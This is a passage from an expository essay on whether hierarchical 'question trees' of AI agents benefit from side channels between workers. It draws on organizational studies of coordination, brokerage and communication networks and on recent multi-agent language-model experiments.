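If managers had allowed only the conversations that the experts' list called for, they would have permitted 349 of the 423 that took place, or 83 percent, and blocked the other 74. They would also have opened 220 channels that nobody used. The experts' knowledge was a good but incomplete guide, even though this engine was a derivative of an existing model. A list for a new kind of product would probably be less complete.

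A parent that foresees most dependencies is still likely to miss some in a large project. If it had an 83 percent chance of foreseeing each dependency, and its oversights were independent, it would foresee all four in the bus example a little less than half the time, and all of 20 dependencies only about 2 percent of the time.

That calculation may be too pessimistic, because not all 74 unexpected conversations concerned an interface the experts had missed. Sosa and colleagues argue that designers discover some interfaces, especially those between different systems of the engine, only once they work on the parts. But two teams may also talk because both of their components affect a third, and some of the conversations may have been unnecessary.

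The 220 interfaces without a conversation are just as hard to interpret. Some may have been oversights, which Sosa and colleagues warn can be extremely costly and lead to major rework. Others may have been too weak to need discussion. The researchers also suspected that some information traveled through a third team. A first tabulation tentatively supported the last two explanations, though it didn't account for each team appearing in many pairs. To the extent that third teams passed the information on, the engine project is evidence for relays as well as for direct talk.

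Besides its component teams, Pratt & Whitney had six teams with no hardware of their own, whose job was to make sure the engine worked as a whole. They talked to almost every component team, so Sosa and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

### When matching talk to tasks seems to help

Cataldo and Herbsleb tested whether congruence improves the work in two large software projects. In one, 114 developers in eight teams at three North American sites worked on a data storage system. In the other, 380 developers in 37 teams across Europe and India worked on a system for cars. In both projects, each component belonged to a single team.

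The researchers counted two developers as actually coordinating if they belonged to the same team or, in a separate measure, worked at the same site. For the storage project, the researchers also checked whether both developers had commented on the same request for a change, and had people read the developers' chat logs to see who had discussed it.

Developers finished requests faster when congruence was higher. Each measure had a fairly small effect on its own, but together they were the second most important factor in the storage project and the third in the car project, behind the developers' experience. In the storage project, a file was also an estimated 18.6 percent less likely to need a fix after release at the highest observed level of team-based congruence than at the lowest. In the car project, the corresponding figure for defects found in late testing was 7.6 percent.

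The result is more convincing because it comes from two projects with very different products and working methods. But congruence wasn't assigned at random, and requests that one team can handle alone may be easier. Cataldo and Herbsleb controlled for the number of files, the developers' experience and several other factors, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Their team and site measures show only that people had the opportunity to talk. The results for comments and chat, which are more relevant to side channels, pointed in the same direction.

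For a question tree, the team measure may support the designer who divides the work well. It is high when dependencies stay inside teams, and a parent can keep them there by giving closely related tasks to the same worker or branch.

### When it doesn't

Other software projects did well with little visible coordination. *Does Socio-Technical Congruence Have an Effect on Software Build Success?* (Kwan, Schröter and Damian, 2011) studied IBM's Rational Team Concert, which had 151 developers at seven sites. A build turns the developers' latest changes into a working program, and it fails if the code doesn't compile or pass its tests. The researchers counted two developers as needing to coordinate if they had changed the same file for the same build, and as coordinating if both had commented on the same item of work.

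Kwan's dissertation, *The Study of Socio-technical Coordination Using A Socio-technical Congruence Model* (2011), covers 191 builds. On average, comments matched only a third of the coordination requirements, yet 131 of the builds succeeded. A closer match was associated with more success in continuous builds, which combined one site's changes with stable parts from the others. In integration builds, which combined the latest work from every site, it was mostly associated with less success. There were only 14 integration builds, so that result is fragile.

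More surprisingly, builds at both extremes succeeded far more often than the 69 percent average. Of the 32 builds with no matched requirements, 30 succeeded, as did 26 of the 28 with every requirement matched. Many of these builds were probably small, since a build with only a few pairs can easily have all or none of them matched. Builds with fewer authors also succeeded more often in general.

Kwan offers several reasons why builds could succeed without comments. The product was modular, and the developers could stay aware of each other's work without writing about it. They also used channels that the records missed, though IBM's team expected people to summarize private discussions in the comments. Comments may be a sign of trouble, because people tend to write more when something has gone wrong. If so, high congruence could be correlated with failed builds without causing them.

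A larger study found no benefit either. In *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*, Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues (2021) analyzed 25 open-source projects, including the data-processing systems Hadoop and Spark. They checked whether developers who worked on the same file or on two related files had communicated on mailing lists or in discussions of reported issues. How often they had done so was unrelated to the number of bugs or the amount of code that developers had to rewrite. Congruence in one period did not predict better code later either.

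Mauerer and colleagues accept that congruence might affect something else. They did not measure how quickly developers finished their work, so their study doesn't contradict Cataldo and Herbsleb's finding on speed. The two studies disagree on failures. Open-source developers can read all of the code and its history, where they may find much of the information that developers in a company would have to ask colleagues for. That explanation fits Colfer and Baldwin's review, but Mauerer and colleagues did not test it.

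These results weaken the claim that every dependency needs a conversation, but they aren't evidence that strict isolation is safe. Developers in all these projects could read each other's code and contact each other whenever they needed to, while A2 could do neither.

### Dependencies that appear during the work

A parent may divide a question well and later find that the division no longer fits. Cataldo and colleagues found in 2006 that coordination requirements were highly volatile and often extended beyond a single team. Cataldo and Herbsleb later reported that, in the storage project, a developer needed to coordinate with 27.2 others in an average month, and 2.9 of those requirements had not existed the month before. In the car project, 5.3 of 25.8 were new. In some months, more than 30 percent were new. In the storage project, these peaks came when developers were working on core features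 that touched several parts of the system. The researchers found no explanation for the peaks in the car project.

Many of the new coordination requirements linked people who had worked on related code before. Among those that crossed team boundaries, 82 percent in the storage project and 85 percent in the car project linked developers who had needed to coordinate at some point in the previous three months. A manager who kept recent channels open would therefore have covered most of them.

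A manager may also foresee some new requirements. If a manager asks a developer to work on a different file, the developer will need to coordinate with new people, and the manager may already know who they are. Cataldo and Herbsleb worked out the requirements afterwards from the files that people had changed, so their figures measure how quickly requirements changed but not how many a manager could have predicted.

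A better reason to doubt that planners can foresee every dependency is that some show up only in a project's history, when developers find that they keep having to change the same two files together. Others are visible in the code, for example when one file uses a function from another. Cataldo and Herbsleb's earlier work found that the history was a better guide to who needed to coordinate than the visible links. In Carlini's compiler, too, some dependencies stayed hidden until pairs of files failed together.

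In the storage and car projects, the share of coordination requirements that stayed inside a single team fell over the years, even though each component still belonged to one team. Cataldo and Herbsleb conclude that the benefits of a modular division diminish as a project matures.

Some developers adapted to this better than others. In the storage project, just 18 developers made half of the changes. Their work required more and more coordination with other teams, and over time they became very good at reaching the right people through chat and comments. The other developers used the same tools but never reached a high level of congruence. Opening a side channel isn't enough if workers can't tell whom to contact, and a worker that exists for 15 minutes has no time to learn who the right contacts are.

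One advantage of a question tree over these projects is that a parent doesn't have to write all its questions at once. P1 can wait for A1's list, see that the company's log includes buses that turned back halfway, and only then tell A3 whether to count them as cancellations. The parent can correct its division of the work after each answer. This makes foresight less important, but it takes longer because A3 can't start until A1 has finished. It also depends on A1 mentioning the problem. If A1 counts such buses and returns only a list of dates, P1 won't know to clarify its question to A3.

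The four dependencies in the bus example differ in how easily a parent could spot them. P2 can see the link between A3 and B1 from its own question to B1. P1 can expect A2 to need the date format, because A2 works from a list of dates, but could easily overlook something so ordinary. P2 would need to know a little accounting to see that the mechanics' wages could count as either a vehicle cost or a staff cost. The definition of a cancellation is the hardest to foresee, because nobody has to decide it until someone comes across a bus that turned back.

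Software might be able to spot dependencies sooner than a parent. *Dependency Forecasting in the Distributed Agile Organization* (Wagstrom and Herbsleb, 2006) proposed generating maps of dependencies automatically, because coordination requirements change too often for managers to keep track of them all. *Timely detection of Coordination Requirements to support collaboration among software developers* (Blincoe, 2012) noted that existing methods still relied on information available only after developers had finished the work, by which time it is too late for them to talk.

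A question tree could in principle do better, since the system can record which data each worker opens. If B2 and B3 both opened the company's payroll, the system could alert P2 or open a channel between the two workers. It would probably raise many false alarms, because workers can read the same file for unrelated reasons. It would also detect the overlap only after the second worker opened the payroll, and by then the first might already have counted the wages and finished.

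## What happens when one parent is the only bridge between workers?

If P2 overlooks the mechanics' wages, B2 and B3 are unlikely to catch the mistake, because only P2 sees both of their questions. Every parent in a strict tree is the only link between its children, and the root is the only link between whole branches. This can be an advantage, because the worker in the middle can combine information that nobody else sees together, but it can also create a bottleneck, because anything that worker misses or has no time to forward goes no further.

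### Structural holes

A structural hole is a gap between groups that rarely exchange information. Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, argues that opinions and habits differ more between groups than within them, so a broker, who connects people with no direct tie to each other, encounters more alternatives than someone whose contacts all know one another. At the simplest level, brokers tell each group about the other's interests and difficulties. They can also carry good practices between groups, notice useful analogies, or combine ideas from both. For example, employees of the design firm IDEO, which has clients in many industries, solve one client's problem with technology that is familiar in another industry.

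Burt measures how few such opportunities a person has with a score called network constraint. For person *i*, it is

*C* = Σ over *j* of [*p*(*i*,*j*) + Σ over *q* of *p*(*i*,*q*) × *p*(*q*,*j*)]²,

where *p*(*i*,*j*) is the share of *i*'s contact time that goes to *j*, and *q* stands for each of *i*'s other contacts. The inner sum measures how much *i* also deals with *j* indirectly, through people they both know. A low score means that *i*'s contacts have little to do with each other.

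A parent with three children, no other contacts, and equally strong ties to each child has a constraint of 0.33 if the children never talk to each other, because each child contributes (1/3)². If the children all talk to each other and each divides its time equally among the parent and two siblings, each child contributes (1/3 + 2 × 1/3 × 1/3)², and the parent's constraint is 0.93.

| Side channels among the three children | Parent's constraint |
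|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 |

So a single side channel takes away much of the parent's special position. A child in a strict tree has only one contact, so its constraint is 1. A channel to a sibling would not lower this, because the parent already talks to that sibling, but a channel to a worker in another branch would halve it to 0.5. By this measure, A3 would gain much more from a channel to B1 than from one to A1.

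### What brokers noticed in a supply chain

In 2001, Burt studied the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. He asked them what one change would most improve the supply chain and who they discussed such matters with. Two senior managers then rated the 455 ideas from 1 to 5 without knowing who had proposed them. Burt rescales constraint, so it runs up to 100 in the table.

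| Manager's constraint | Average rating | Ideas that both judges dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 11–45 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 46–71 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 72–100 | 1.5 | 43% |

Constraint still predicted the ratings after Burt controlled for rank, age, education and several other factors. Senior managers had better ideas on average, but that advantage disappeared once he compared managers with similar networks. The company also rewarded brokers. Someone with a constraint of 10 had an estimated 68 percent chance of a promotion or an above-average raise the following year, compared with 28 percent at a constraint of 100.

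These are correlations, and people with good ideas may attract a wider range of contacts. The judges each ran a large business unit, so they may also have favored ideas about connecting units, which brokers are more likely to have. Burt doubts this but says only an experiment could settle it.

The company looked rather like a tree. Among its 89 most senior supply-chain managers, only 15 of 514 ties ran directly between different business units, while 178 involved headquarters. When Burt removed headquarters from the map, the average distance between two managers rose from 3.2 steps to 5.2. Headquarters was the main bridge between units, but it left many gaps that managers could bridge themselves.

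However, most of the good ideas went nowhere. A broker's idea helps others only if it spreads beyond a small circle, and managers usually discussed theirs with their closest colleagues, who already talked to each other. Ten months later, Burt gave the executive who now ran the supply chain a list of 100 ideas, including all the highest-rated ones. As far as the executive knew, only 16 of the people behind them had tried to win support.

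A question tree partly solves this problem, because each parent has to report to the worker above it. If R noticed that one depot's old buses caused both the cancellations and the repair bills, it would put that into the final answer. But R can make that connection between the branches only if its children mention the depot in their reports. The workers at the bottom depend on their parents even more, since P1 doesn't have to tell A3 what it has learned from A1.

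### A broker who makes introductions

A broker can also give up the middle position. In 2005, the management scholar David Obstfeld described a broker who introduces people and helps them work together instead of keeping them apart. In the bus example, R could notice that A3 and B1 are dealing with the same routes and open a channel between them. R would use its overview to decide who talks, but the route numbers wouldn't have to pass through R.

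Introducing the two workers to each other combines much of what is attractive in both arrangements, but a strict tree forbids it. A human broker may also have reasons to avoid it. In the company Burt studied, managers whose contacts didn't know each other were better paid and more likely to be promoted, so a manager who introduced those contacts could lose some of that advantage. A parent in a question tree has no career to protect, but it may be too busy to notice that two workers need an introduction.

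### How much traffic reaches the root

Suppose a root has ten children, and each child is the parent of ten workers. The 100 workers at the bottom form 4,950 pairs, of which 450 share a parent. The other 4,500, or 91 percent of all pairs, can reach each other only through the root.

If each worker sends one message to a colleague chosen at random, about 91 messages pass through the root, compared with about 19 through each of the ten parents. At ten seconds per message, the root would spend its whole 15 minutes forwarding. If each of the 100 workers had ten more below it, about 901 of 1,000 messages would pass through the root, which would take two and a half hours to forward. The parents just above the bottom would still handle only about 20 each. A bigger tree therefore puts nearly all the extra strain on the top.

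Real messages are less evenly spread. If parents keep related questions together and only 5 percent of messages leave their main branch, the root handles five messages in the smaller tree and 50 in the larger one. That load is manageable, but it still grows in proportion to the number of workers.

Software could start a fresh copy of the root for each message, which a company can't do with its chief executive. The copies could forward any number of messages at once, which would remove the bottleneck. But a copy that sees only one message can't compare it with what the other branches report, so the tree would lose the overview that made the root's position valuable.

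### Five people and a missing symbol

In the late 1940s, the psychologist Alex Bavelas and his colleagues at MIT began testing how the pattern of communication channels affects small groups. Harold Leavitt ran the best-known experiment, which he reported in his thesis, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949), and published as an article in 1951. He put 100 undergraduates into 20 groups of five. Members sat around a table, separated by partitions, and passed written messages through slots. Each had a card with five of six possible symbols, and everyone had to identify the one symbol that appeared on all five cards. Each group solved 15 such problems.

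Leavitt blocked some of the slots to create four networks, with five groups in each:

- In the wheel, one person could exchange messages with each of the other four, who could not reach each other.
- In the chain, the five formed a line.
- In the Y, three people formed a line, and two more had channels only to the person at one end of it.
- In the circle, each person could write to two neighbors, with no one in the middle.

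The first three are trees in the mathematical sense, and the wheel is a parent with four children. The circle has one more link than the others, so messages can go around in either direction. The table gives averages per group, except for enjoyment, which is an average of individual ratings.

| | Wheel | Y | Chain | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct solution (seconds) | 32.0 | 35.4 | 53.2 | 50.4 |
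| Fewest messages in a correct solution | 8.0 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| Errors over 15 problems | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 | 16.6 |
| Enjoyment of own job (0–100) | 46.7 | 58.4 | 62.3 | 65.6 |

The wheel was quick and used few messages. Any network of five needs at least eight, because it takes four to gather the information in one place and four to send out the answer. Speed varied too much between groups for firm conclusions about typical times, but the wheel's fastest solutions were faster than the circle's by a statistically significant margin. A single bridge was an advantage on a task that only required collecting and comparing facts.

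Many participants realized that they could save time by sending only the symbol missing from their card. In one wheel group, the person at the center didn't understand this shortcut, apparently took the single symbols for answers, and passed them on to everybody. The group was stuck for several problems, which explains why the wheel's average number of errors is so high; the median wheel group made only four. The mistake closely resembles A2's misreading of the dates, except that it happened at the center and therefore reached everyone. In at least one wheel group, somebody who suggested the shortcut was ordered not to use it.

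People in the circle made more errors but corrected a larger share of them, about 61 percent compared with 37 percent in the chain. Leavitt's explanation is that someone with only one source accepts whatever answer arrives, while someone with two sources can compare their answers. This is an argument for side channels, but an uncertain one, because the circle groups still ended up with as many uncorrected errors as the chain groups and far more than the Y groups.

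People at the center of the wheel also enjoyed the work much more, rating their enjoyment at 97 out of 100 on average, while the averages for the four outer seats ranged from 20 to 43. When Leavitt tried the chain on some graduate students he knew, the two at the ends pulled down the partition between them and insisted on talking aloud. Such boredom matters to a company that wants to keep its staff, but much less to the designer of a question tree.

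### The network and the learning of roles

Leavitt calculated that a perfectly organized circle would be the fastest network, needing only three rounds of messages while others need up to five. But none of the circle groups worked out a consistent procedure. The wheel groups had usually settled into one by the fourth or fifth problem, because they had little choice in that layout. When he asked participants how their group could improve, 17 of the 25 people in the circle mentioned planning or organization, compared with three in the wheel.

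Guetzkow and Simon (1955) argued in *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* that the network matters more for how easily a group learns to organize than for how well it can perform once it has. That would explain why the circle did badly despite its theoretical advantage.

More practice doesn't always solve the problem. In *Some Effects of Prolonged Experience in Communication Nets* (Shaw and Rothschild, 1956), groups worked in the same network for several days. Groups with a single hub organized themselves around it, and groups in which everybody could write to everybody mostly did. Groups in which each person could reach several others, but not all, appeared completely disorganized. Adding a few side channels without saying what they are for could therefore leave workers worse off than either a strict tree or a fully open network.

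For a question tree, this favors side channels if the designer's instructions tell workers whom to contact and about what, because they then don't have to learn it by trial and error. If workers have to figure it out themselves, the strict tree has a strong advantage, because its layout already settles most of the roles.

The symbol task is also unusually easy for the person in the middle. The psychologist Marvin Shaw examined harder problems in *Some effects of problem complexity upon problem solution efficiency* (1954). He came to argue that centralized networks suit simple problems, but that networks with more connections work better for complex ones, which can overload the person at the center.

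A later pilot study, *Simulation*, also suggests that the wheel loses its advantage on harder work. Participants made management decisions in a computer simulation and communicated by office telephone, and the chain outperformed the wheel. A chain is still a tree, though, so the result supports sharing the middle position among several people, but not necessarily letting everyone talk to everyone.

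### Where extra links relieve the top

Experiments with five people can't show what happens in an organization of thousands. Dodds, Watts and Sabel (2003), in *Information exchange and the robustness of organizational networks*, used a computer model to find out where extra links would help most. They began with a strict hierarchy of about 3,900 people on six levels, with five subordinates for each superior. Then they added links at random, with some links more likely than others. The probability of a link between two people is proportional to

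exp(−*D*/λ) × exp(−*x*/ζ).

Here *D* is the number of levels from the top of the hierarchy down to the pair's closest common boss. The distance *x* is √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the numbers of levels from that boss down to each person. A small λ concentrates the new links among pairs whose closest common boss is near the top of the hierarchy, and a small ζ concentrates them among pairs who are close to their common boss.

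With both parameters at 0.5, the formula gives the pair P1 and P2 in the bus example a weight of 1, since their boss is the root and *x* is 0. A pair of siblings such as A1 and A2 gets 0.14, and the pair A3 and B1 gets 0.007, so the most likely new link is between the two parents.

Different values of λ and ζ produce five broad network patterns. Dodds and colleagues sent messages through each and measured the share that passed through the busiest person. They also removed people, starting from the top, to see whether the rest stayed connected.

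| Pattern | Where the extra links go | Relief for the busiest person | Connection after losses at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anywhere | Poor | Very good |
| Local team | Between people with the same boss | Poor | Worst |
| Random interdivisional | Between different main divisions | Poor | Very good |
| Core-periphery | Among people near the top | Good, but unreliable | Poor |
| Multiscale | At every level, most densely near the top | Good | Nearly as good as random |

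The multiscale pattern was the only one to do well on both tests. Most of the benefit came from the first 3,900 or so extra links, about one per person, out of more than seven million possible pairs. In another test, Dodds and colleagues limited how many messages each person could handle and estimated how large each organization could grow before someone exceeded that limit. The maximum size was about 1,600 people with random links, 1,800 with local teams, 5,500 with a core-periphery pattern and 9,300 with a multiscale one.

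The poor result for local teams matters here because their links represent channels between siblings in the model. These channels would match three of the four coordination requirements in the bus example, but they can't take traffic off the root, since siblings never needed the root to reach each other. A designer worried about missed details between siblings should therefore add different links from one worried about an overloaded root.

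Adding links does not always help. In the core-periphery pattern, extra links sometimes increased the load on the busiest person, and small changes in the parameters could turn one of the best networks into one of the worst.

The advantages also depend on the work. If nobody needs to exchange messages and nobody fails, all the networks perform identically, and a strict hierarchy is the best choice because it has the fewest links to maintain. The networks also perform equally well if people need to contact only their immediate teammates. They perform differently when work in distant parts of the organization is connected in ways nobody can predict.

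The model also generously assumes that everyone knows roughly where each recipient sits and which of their own contacts is closest to that person, whereas A3 may not know that B1 exists. It assumes that every message arrives intact, however many people forward it. It leaves out the danger that well-connected workers settle on one solution too early, as Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents did. Its intermediaries only forward messages, but Burt's main reason for having a broker is that a broker can notice when two messages belong together. Dodds and colleagues therefore measure the drawback of a central position but not its main benefit.

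Their other test, on staying connected, probably matters less for AI workers than for a company, because a fresh copy can replace a parent that fails. The result on congestion is more useful, because it suggests that a designer can reduce the load on the root without connecting every worker to every other. In the tree with 100 workers at the bottom, 45 links would connect each of the ten parents to all the others, and the 4,500 pairs of workers from different branches could then communicate without going through the root. Connecting those pairs directly would take 4,500 links.

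In the bus example, one link between P1 and P2 is enough. A3's list of routes would then reach B1 in three steps instead of four, without involving R. For R to keep its overview, P1 and P2 would have to tell it what they had exchanged, as Fayol required of anyone who used his bridge. R could read that report when it had time, without holding up either branch.

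## Do direct messages between workers help language-model agents?

In Dodds and colleagues' model, every message arrives intact and the recipient understands it. Language-model agents may misread a message, ignore it, or put so much effort into answering it that their own work suffers. Extra links could therefore make a group of agents perform worse. Several research teams have tested this by giving the same tasks to the same models and changing who may write to whom.

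### One tree, with and without side channels

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways to organize agents. Each agent was a language model that worked step by step, used tools such as a search engine, and saw the result of each step before choosing the next. The study covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of tasks, and 260 combinations of model, tasks and arrangement. The researchers kept the prompts and tools the same and matched the total amount of reasoning, so that a group could not win simply by thinking more than a single agent. They tested these arrangements:

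- **Single agent.** One agent does everything.
- **Independent.** Three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralized.** An orchestrator gives work to three agents over as many as five rounds and combines what they return.
- **Decentralized.** Three agents with no orchestrator write to each other over three rounds and try to agree.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents as in the centralized arrangement, but they can also exchange a limited number of messages with each other.

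The centralized arrangement is a strict one-level tree, and the hybrid adds side channels between siblings, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what side channels add. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

| Tasks | Single agent | Tree (centralized) | Tree with side channels (hybrid) | Peers only (decentralized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
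| Office work (Workbench) | 62.9 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Making items in Minecraft (Plancraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 | 33.2 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 | 49.4 |
| Command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4 | 27.8 | 29.4 | 32.2 |

In one passage, the paper puts the hybrid's score on Workbench 1.2 percent below the single agent's, which matches the figure in the table, but another passage puts it 21 percent below. The second figure must be a mistake, because the paper's chart shows no arrangement more than 11 percent below the single agent on these tasks.

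Side channels made little difference overall. The tree succeeded 46.3 percent of the time and the hybrid 45.2 percent, a gap that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.54). Some of the differences in the table amount to only a few tasks. On the software faults, where each model attempted only 20 tasks, the hybrid solved 92 of 180 and the tree solved 91. On the command-line jobs, the hybrid solved 53 and the tree 50.

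The largest gain from side channels was on Plancraft, where dividing the work was a mistake. To make a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the item. The orchestrator instead assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting, even though each step depends on the one before it. Side channels may have helped by letting agents pass on what they had just learned, but Kim and colleagues did not test that explanation. Even with side channels, the hybrid completed far fewer tasks than one agent working alone.

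In financial analysis, by contrast, the agents needed little from each other. One could study the news, another the company's official filings and a third its operations. James Thompson would have called this pooled interdependence. The tree did almost twice as well as a single agent, and adding side channels lowered its score by 2.7 points.

The sixth set of tasks, BrowseComp-Plus, requires agents to find information scattered over many web pages. Kim and colleagues ran these tasks again with three newer models, and the hybrid never came out ahead:

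| Model | Single agent | Tree | Tree with side channels | Peers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 48 | 39 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 44 | 44 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 48 | 40 | 40 |

With 100 tasks per model, luck could account for much of a gap of eight or nine points. But the researchers had fitted a statistical model to their earlier results, and it predicted that the hybrid would be the best arrangement for all three language models, with a score of 56 percent. The actual scores were 12 to 17 points lower. The earlier results may therefore be a poor guide to how side channels will affect a more capable model.

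### What the messages cost

A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. The tree took 27.7 turns and the hybrid 44.3, which is 285 and 515 percent more than the single agent. Because the total amount of reasoning was fixed, agents that spent more turns on messages had less left for the task. The comparison therefore tests whether side channels are worth the loss of other work. They might look better if agents were given extra reasoning for messages.

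The number of turns also rises faster than the number of agents. Across the arrangements, Kim and colleagues found that it roughly followed

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724,

where *n* is the number of agents. By this formula, going from three agents to six nearly triples the turns, and ten agents would need about 157. The formula describes averages over very different arrangements, so it is a poor guide to any one of them, but it suggests why the researchers expect each agent's share of a fixed budget to become very thin beyond three or four agents.

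Agents in the hybrid also made more coordination mistakes. Kim and colleagues counted cases in which agents misinterpreted a message, clashed over who should do what, or had conflicting information about the state of the work. The rate of these failures was 1.8 percent in the tree, 3.2 percent among peers without an orchestrator and 12.4 percent in the hybrid. The researchers think the hybrid's communication rules were too complicated for the agents to follow reliably. An agent in the hybrid has to deal with an orchestrator and two colleagues at once, which is close to having two bosses.

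Numerical errors were also more common in the hybrid. These are mistakes in rounding and converting units that build up until a result is off by more than 5 percent. The rate was between 20.9 and 24.1 percent for single agents. It fell to 18.3 percent in the tree, where the orchestrator checked partial results, but rose to 26.4 percent in the hybrid, where errors spread from one agent to another. This complicates the case for using a side channel to prevent misread dates, because A1 could pass A2 a wrong total through the same channel it uses to explain the date format.

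A broader measure shows a smaller difference. The researchers estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent set at 1. The tree scored 4.4, the hybrid 5.1 and the independent agents 17.2. But once they accounted for other features of the systems, this measure had no significant effect on performance, so the gap between 4.4 and 5.1 deserves little weight.

The study is the best available test of side channels in a tree, but it is narrow. Its tree has only one level, so it includes pairs in the same branch, like A1 and A2, but none in different branches, like A3 and B1. Nobody chose which agents should talk or what they should talk about. The researchers also used the same prompts for every model instead of tuning them for each one, and agents with better instructions might waste fewer messages. The newest models tested date from 2025.

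### Groups without an orchestrator

Messages mattered much more when no orchestrator was present. Overall, independent agents succeeded 37.0 percent of the time, and agents that could message each other succeeded 47.7 percent of the time. On Plancraft, messages raised the score from 17.0 to 33.2 percent. On BrowseComp-Plus, independent agents did 35 percent worse than a single agent, while agents that could message each other did 9 percent better.

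Some of that difference arises because the system joined the independent agents' outputs crudely, without even taking a vote. But either a parent or the agents themselves must compare the answers, and when a parent already does, the agents have less to gain from talking to each other. That would explain why messages helped the independent agents a lot and the tree hardly at all. The peers also did about as well as the tree, with higher average scores on four of the six sets of tasks, so a group of three can apparently do without a parent if its members can talk.

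Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested groups of 4 to 100 agents. They used AgentsNet, a collection of puzzles in which each agent can write only to its neighbors in a fixed network:

- In coloring, each agent chooses a color that none of its neighbors has.
- In matching, agents form pairs with their neighbors.
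- In vertex cover, the group selects as few agents as possible so that every link has a selected agent at one end.
- In leader election, the group chooses exactly one leader.
- In consensus, everyone settles on the same value.

Agents in a hierarchy did well when they only had to satisfy their neighbors. With 50 agents, the hierarchy scored 98 percent on coloring and 80 percent on matching. When all 50 agents could write to one another, they scored 24 percent on matching, perhaps because each agent had 49 possible partners and only three rounds to settle on one, compared with 13 rounds in the hierarchy.

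The results for consensus were the reverse. Only the fully connected groups reached it at every size, always in three rounds. With 100 agents, they used about 2.6 million tokens, while the hierarchy used 8.3 million over 15 rounds. The fully connected groups used fewer tokens despite having many more links because their conversations ended sooner.

The hierarchy had trouble reaching consensus even though it had enough time to pass every value to one agent and send that agent's decision back. Orogat and colleagues allowed twice as many rounds as there were steps between the two most distant agents, plus one. Clusters of agents settled on different values and never merged. All agents had the same instructions, so apparently none had the job of collecting the values. People in Leavitt's wheel took four or five problems to work out a routine, and these agents had no practice. An orchestrator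 told to gather the values and announce a result would probably have done much better.

More links don't guarantee agreement either. In leader election, both fully connected groups and hierarchies succeeded only when they were very small, although this puzzle also depends on information from the whole group.

These results may not carry over directly to question trees, because adding a link in the coloring task gives an agent another colleague to write to but also another color to avoid. A side channel in a real question tree wouldn't create a new dependency. Orogat and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, so small differences between networks may be due to chance.

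### When everyone answers the same question

In Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, every agent receives the whole question, and the group's answer is the one with the most votes. The researchers built their agents from four small open models and five prompt styles, one of which asks for a plan before the answer.

The experiment compared a tree with a full mesh, in which every agent hears from every other. In the tree, eight agents answered alone. Four more each read two of those answers before giving their own, two read those four answers, and one at the top read the last two. In the mesh, all agents first answered alone, then read everyone else's answers and had one chance to revise. The table shows the change in the average member's accuracy, in percentage points, relative to agents that never communicated.

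| Questions | Tree | Full mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | +5.0 | +7.4 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −0.3 | +3.2 |
| Expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +0.9 | +4.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +2.6 | +5.9 |
| Difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | −0.2 | +2.8 |

The mesh looks better on every test, but eight of the 15 agents in the tree never saw another agent's answer, so they had nothing to learn from. More importantly, the accuracy of the group's final answer varied little between arrangements. Messages mostly helped weaker agents reach the answer the group would have given anyway.

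They also made the agents' mistakes more alike. For two isolated agents with different underlying models and prompts, the correlation between one answering correctly and the other doing so was about 0.35. The tree added 0.07 to this, and the mesh added 0.12. A chain in which each agent read all the earlier answers added the most, 0.18. Individual members became more accurate, but shared errors weaken a vote among them.

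Huang and colleagues warn that communication can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. On the questions about misconceptions, 26 percent of answers that were correct in isolation were wrong in the mesh, and 31 percent were wrong in the tree. Persuasion probably didn't cause most of these changes. In another arrangement, only one agent read the others' answers, yet 23 percent of correct answers still became wrong. Language models often answer differently when asked the same question twice, and the researchers' measure includes that variation.

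Agreement was also a somewhat better guide to accuracy in the tree and the mesh than among isolated agents. Ideally, an answer that 80 percent of a group agrees on would be right 80 percent of the time. The average gap between agreement and accuracy was 18.0 points for isolated agents, 14.8 for the tree and 14.6 for the mesh. Isolated agents often agreed too little, because those that were wrong gave many different wrong answers. Communication sometimes led agents to agree too much, especially when agents in a chain answered questions about misconceptions and settled on the same false belief.

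No arrangement was best for every question. Huang and colleagues trained a program to estimate how trustworthy each group's answer was, then used it to choose among the five arrangements for each question. This raised accuracy to 67.2 percent, from 65.2 percent with the best single arrangement on each test. The method required running all five arrangements, so the improvement may not justify the extra computation.

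### More branches than anyone can merge

In a large group, agents can produce new ideas and objections faster than anyone combines them. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied groups of 8 to 512 agents on coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. The networks included chains, trees, meshes and fully connected groups. All agents in a run used the same language model, and the amount of work grew with group size.

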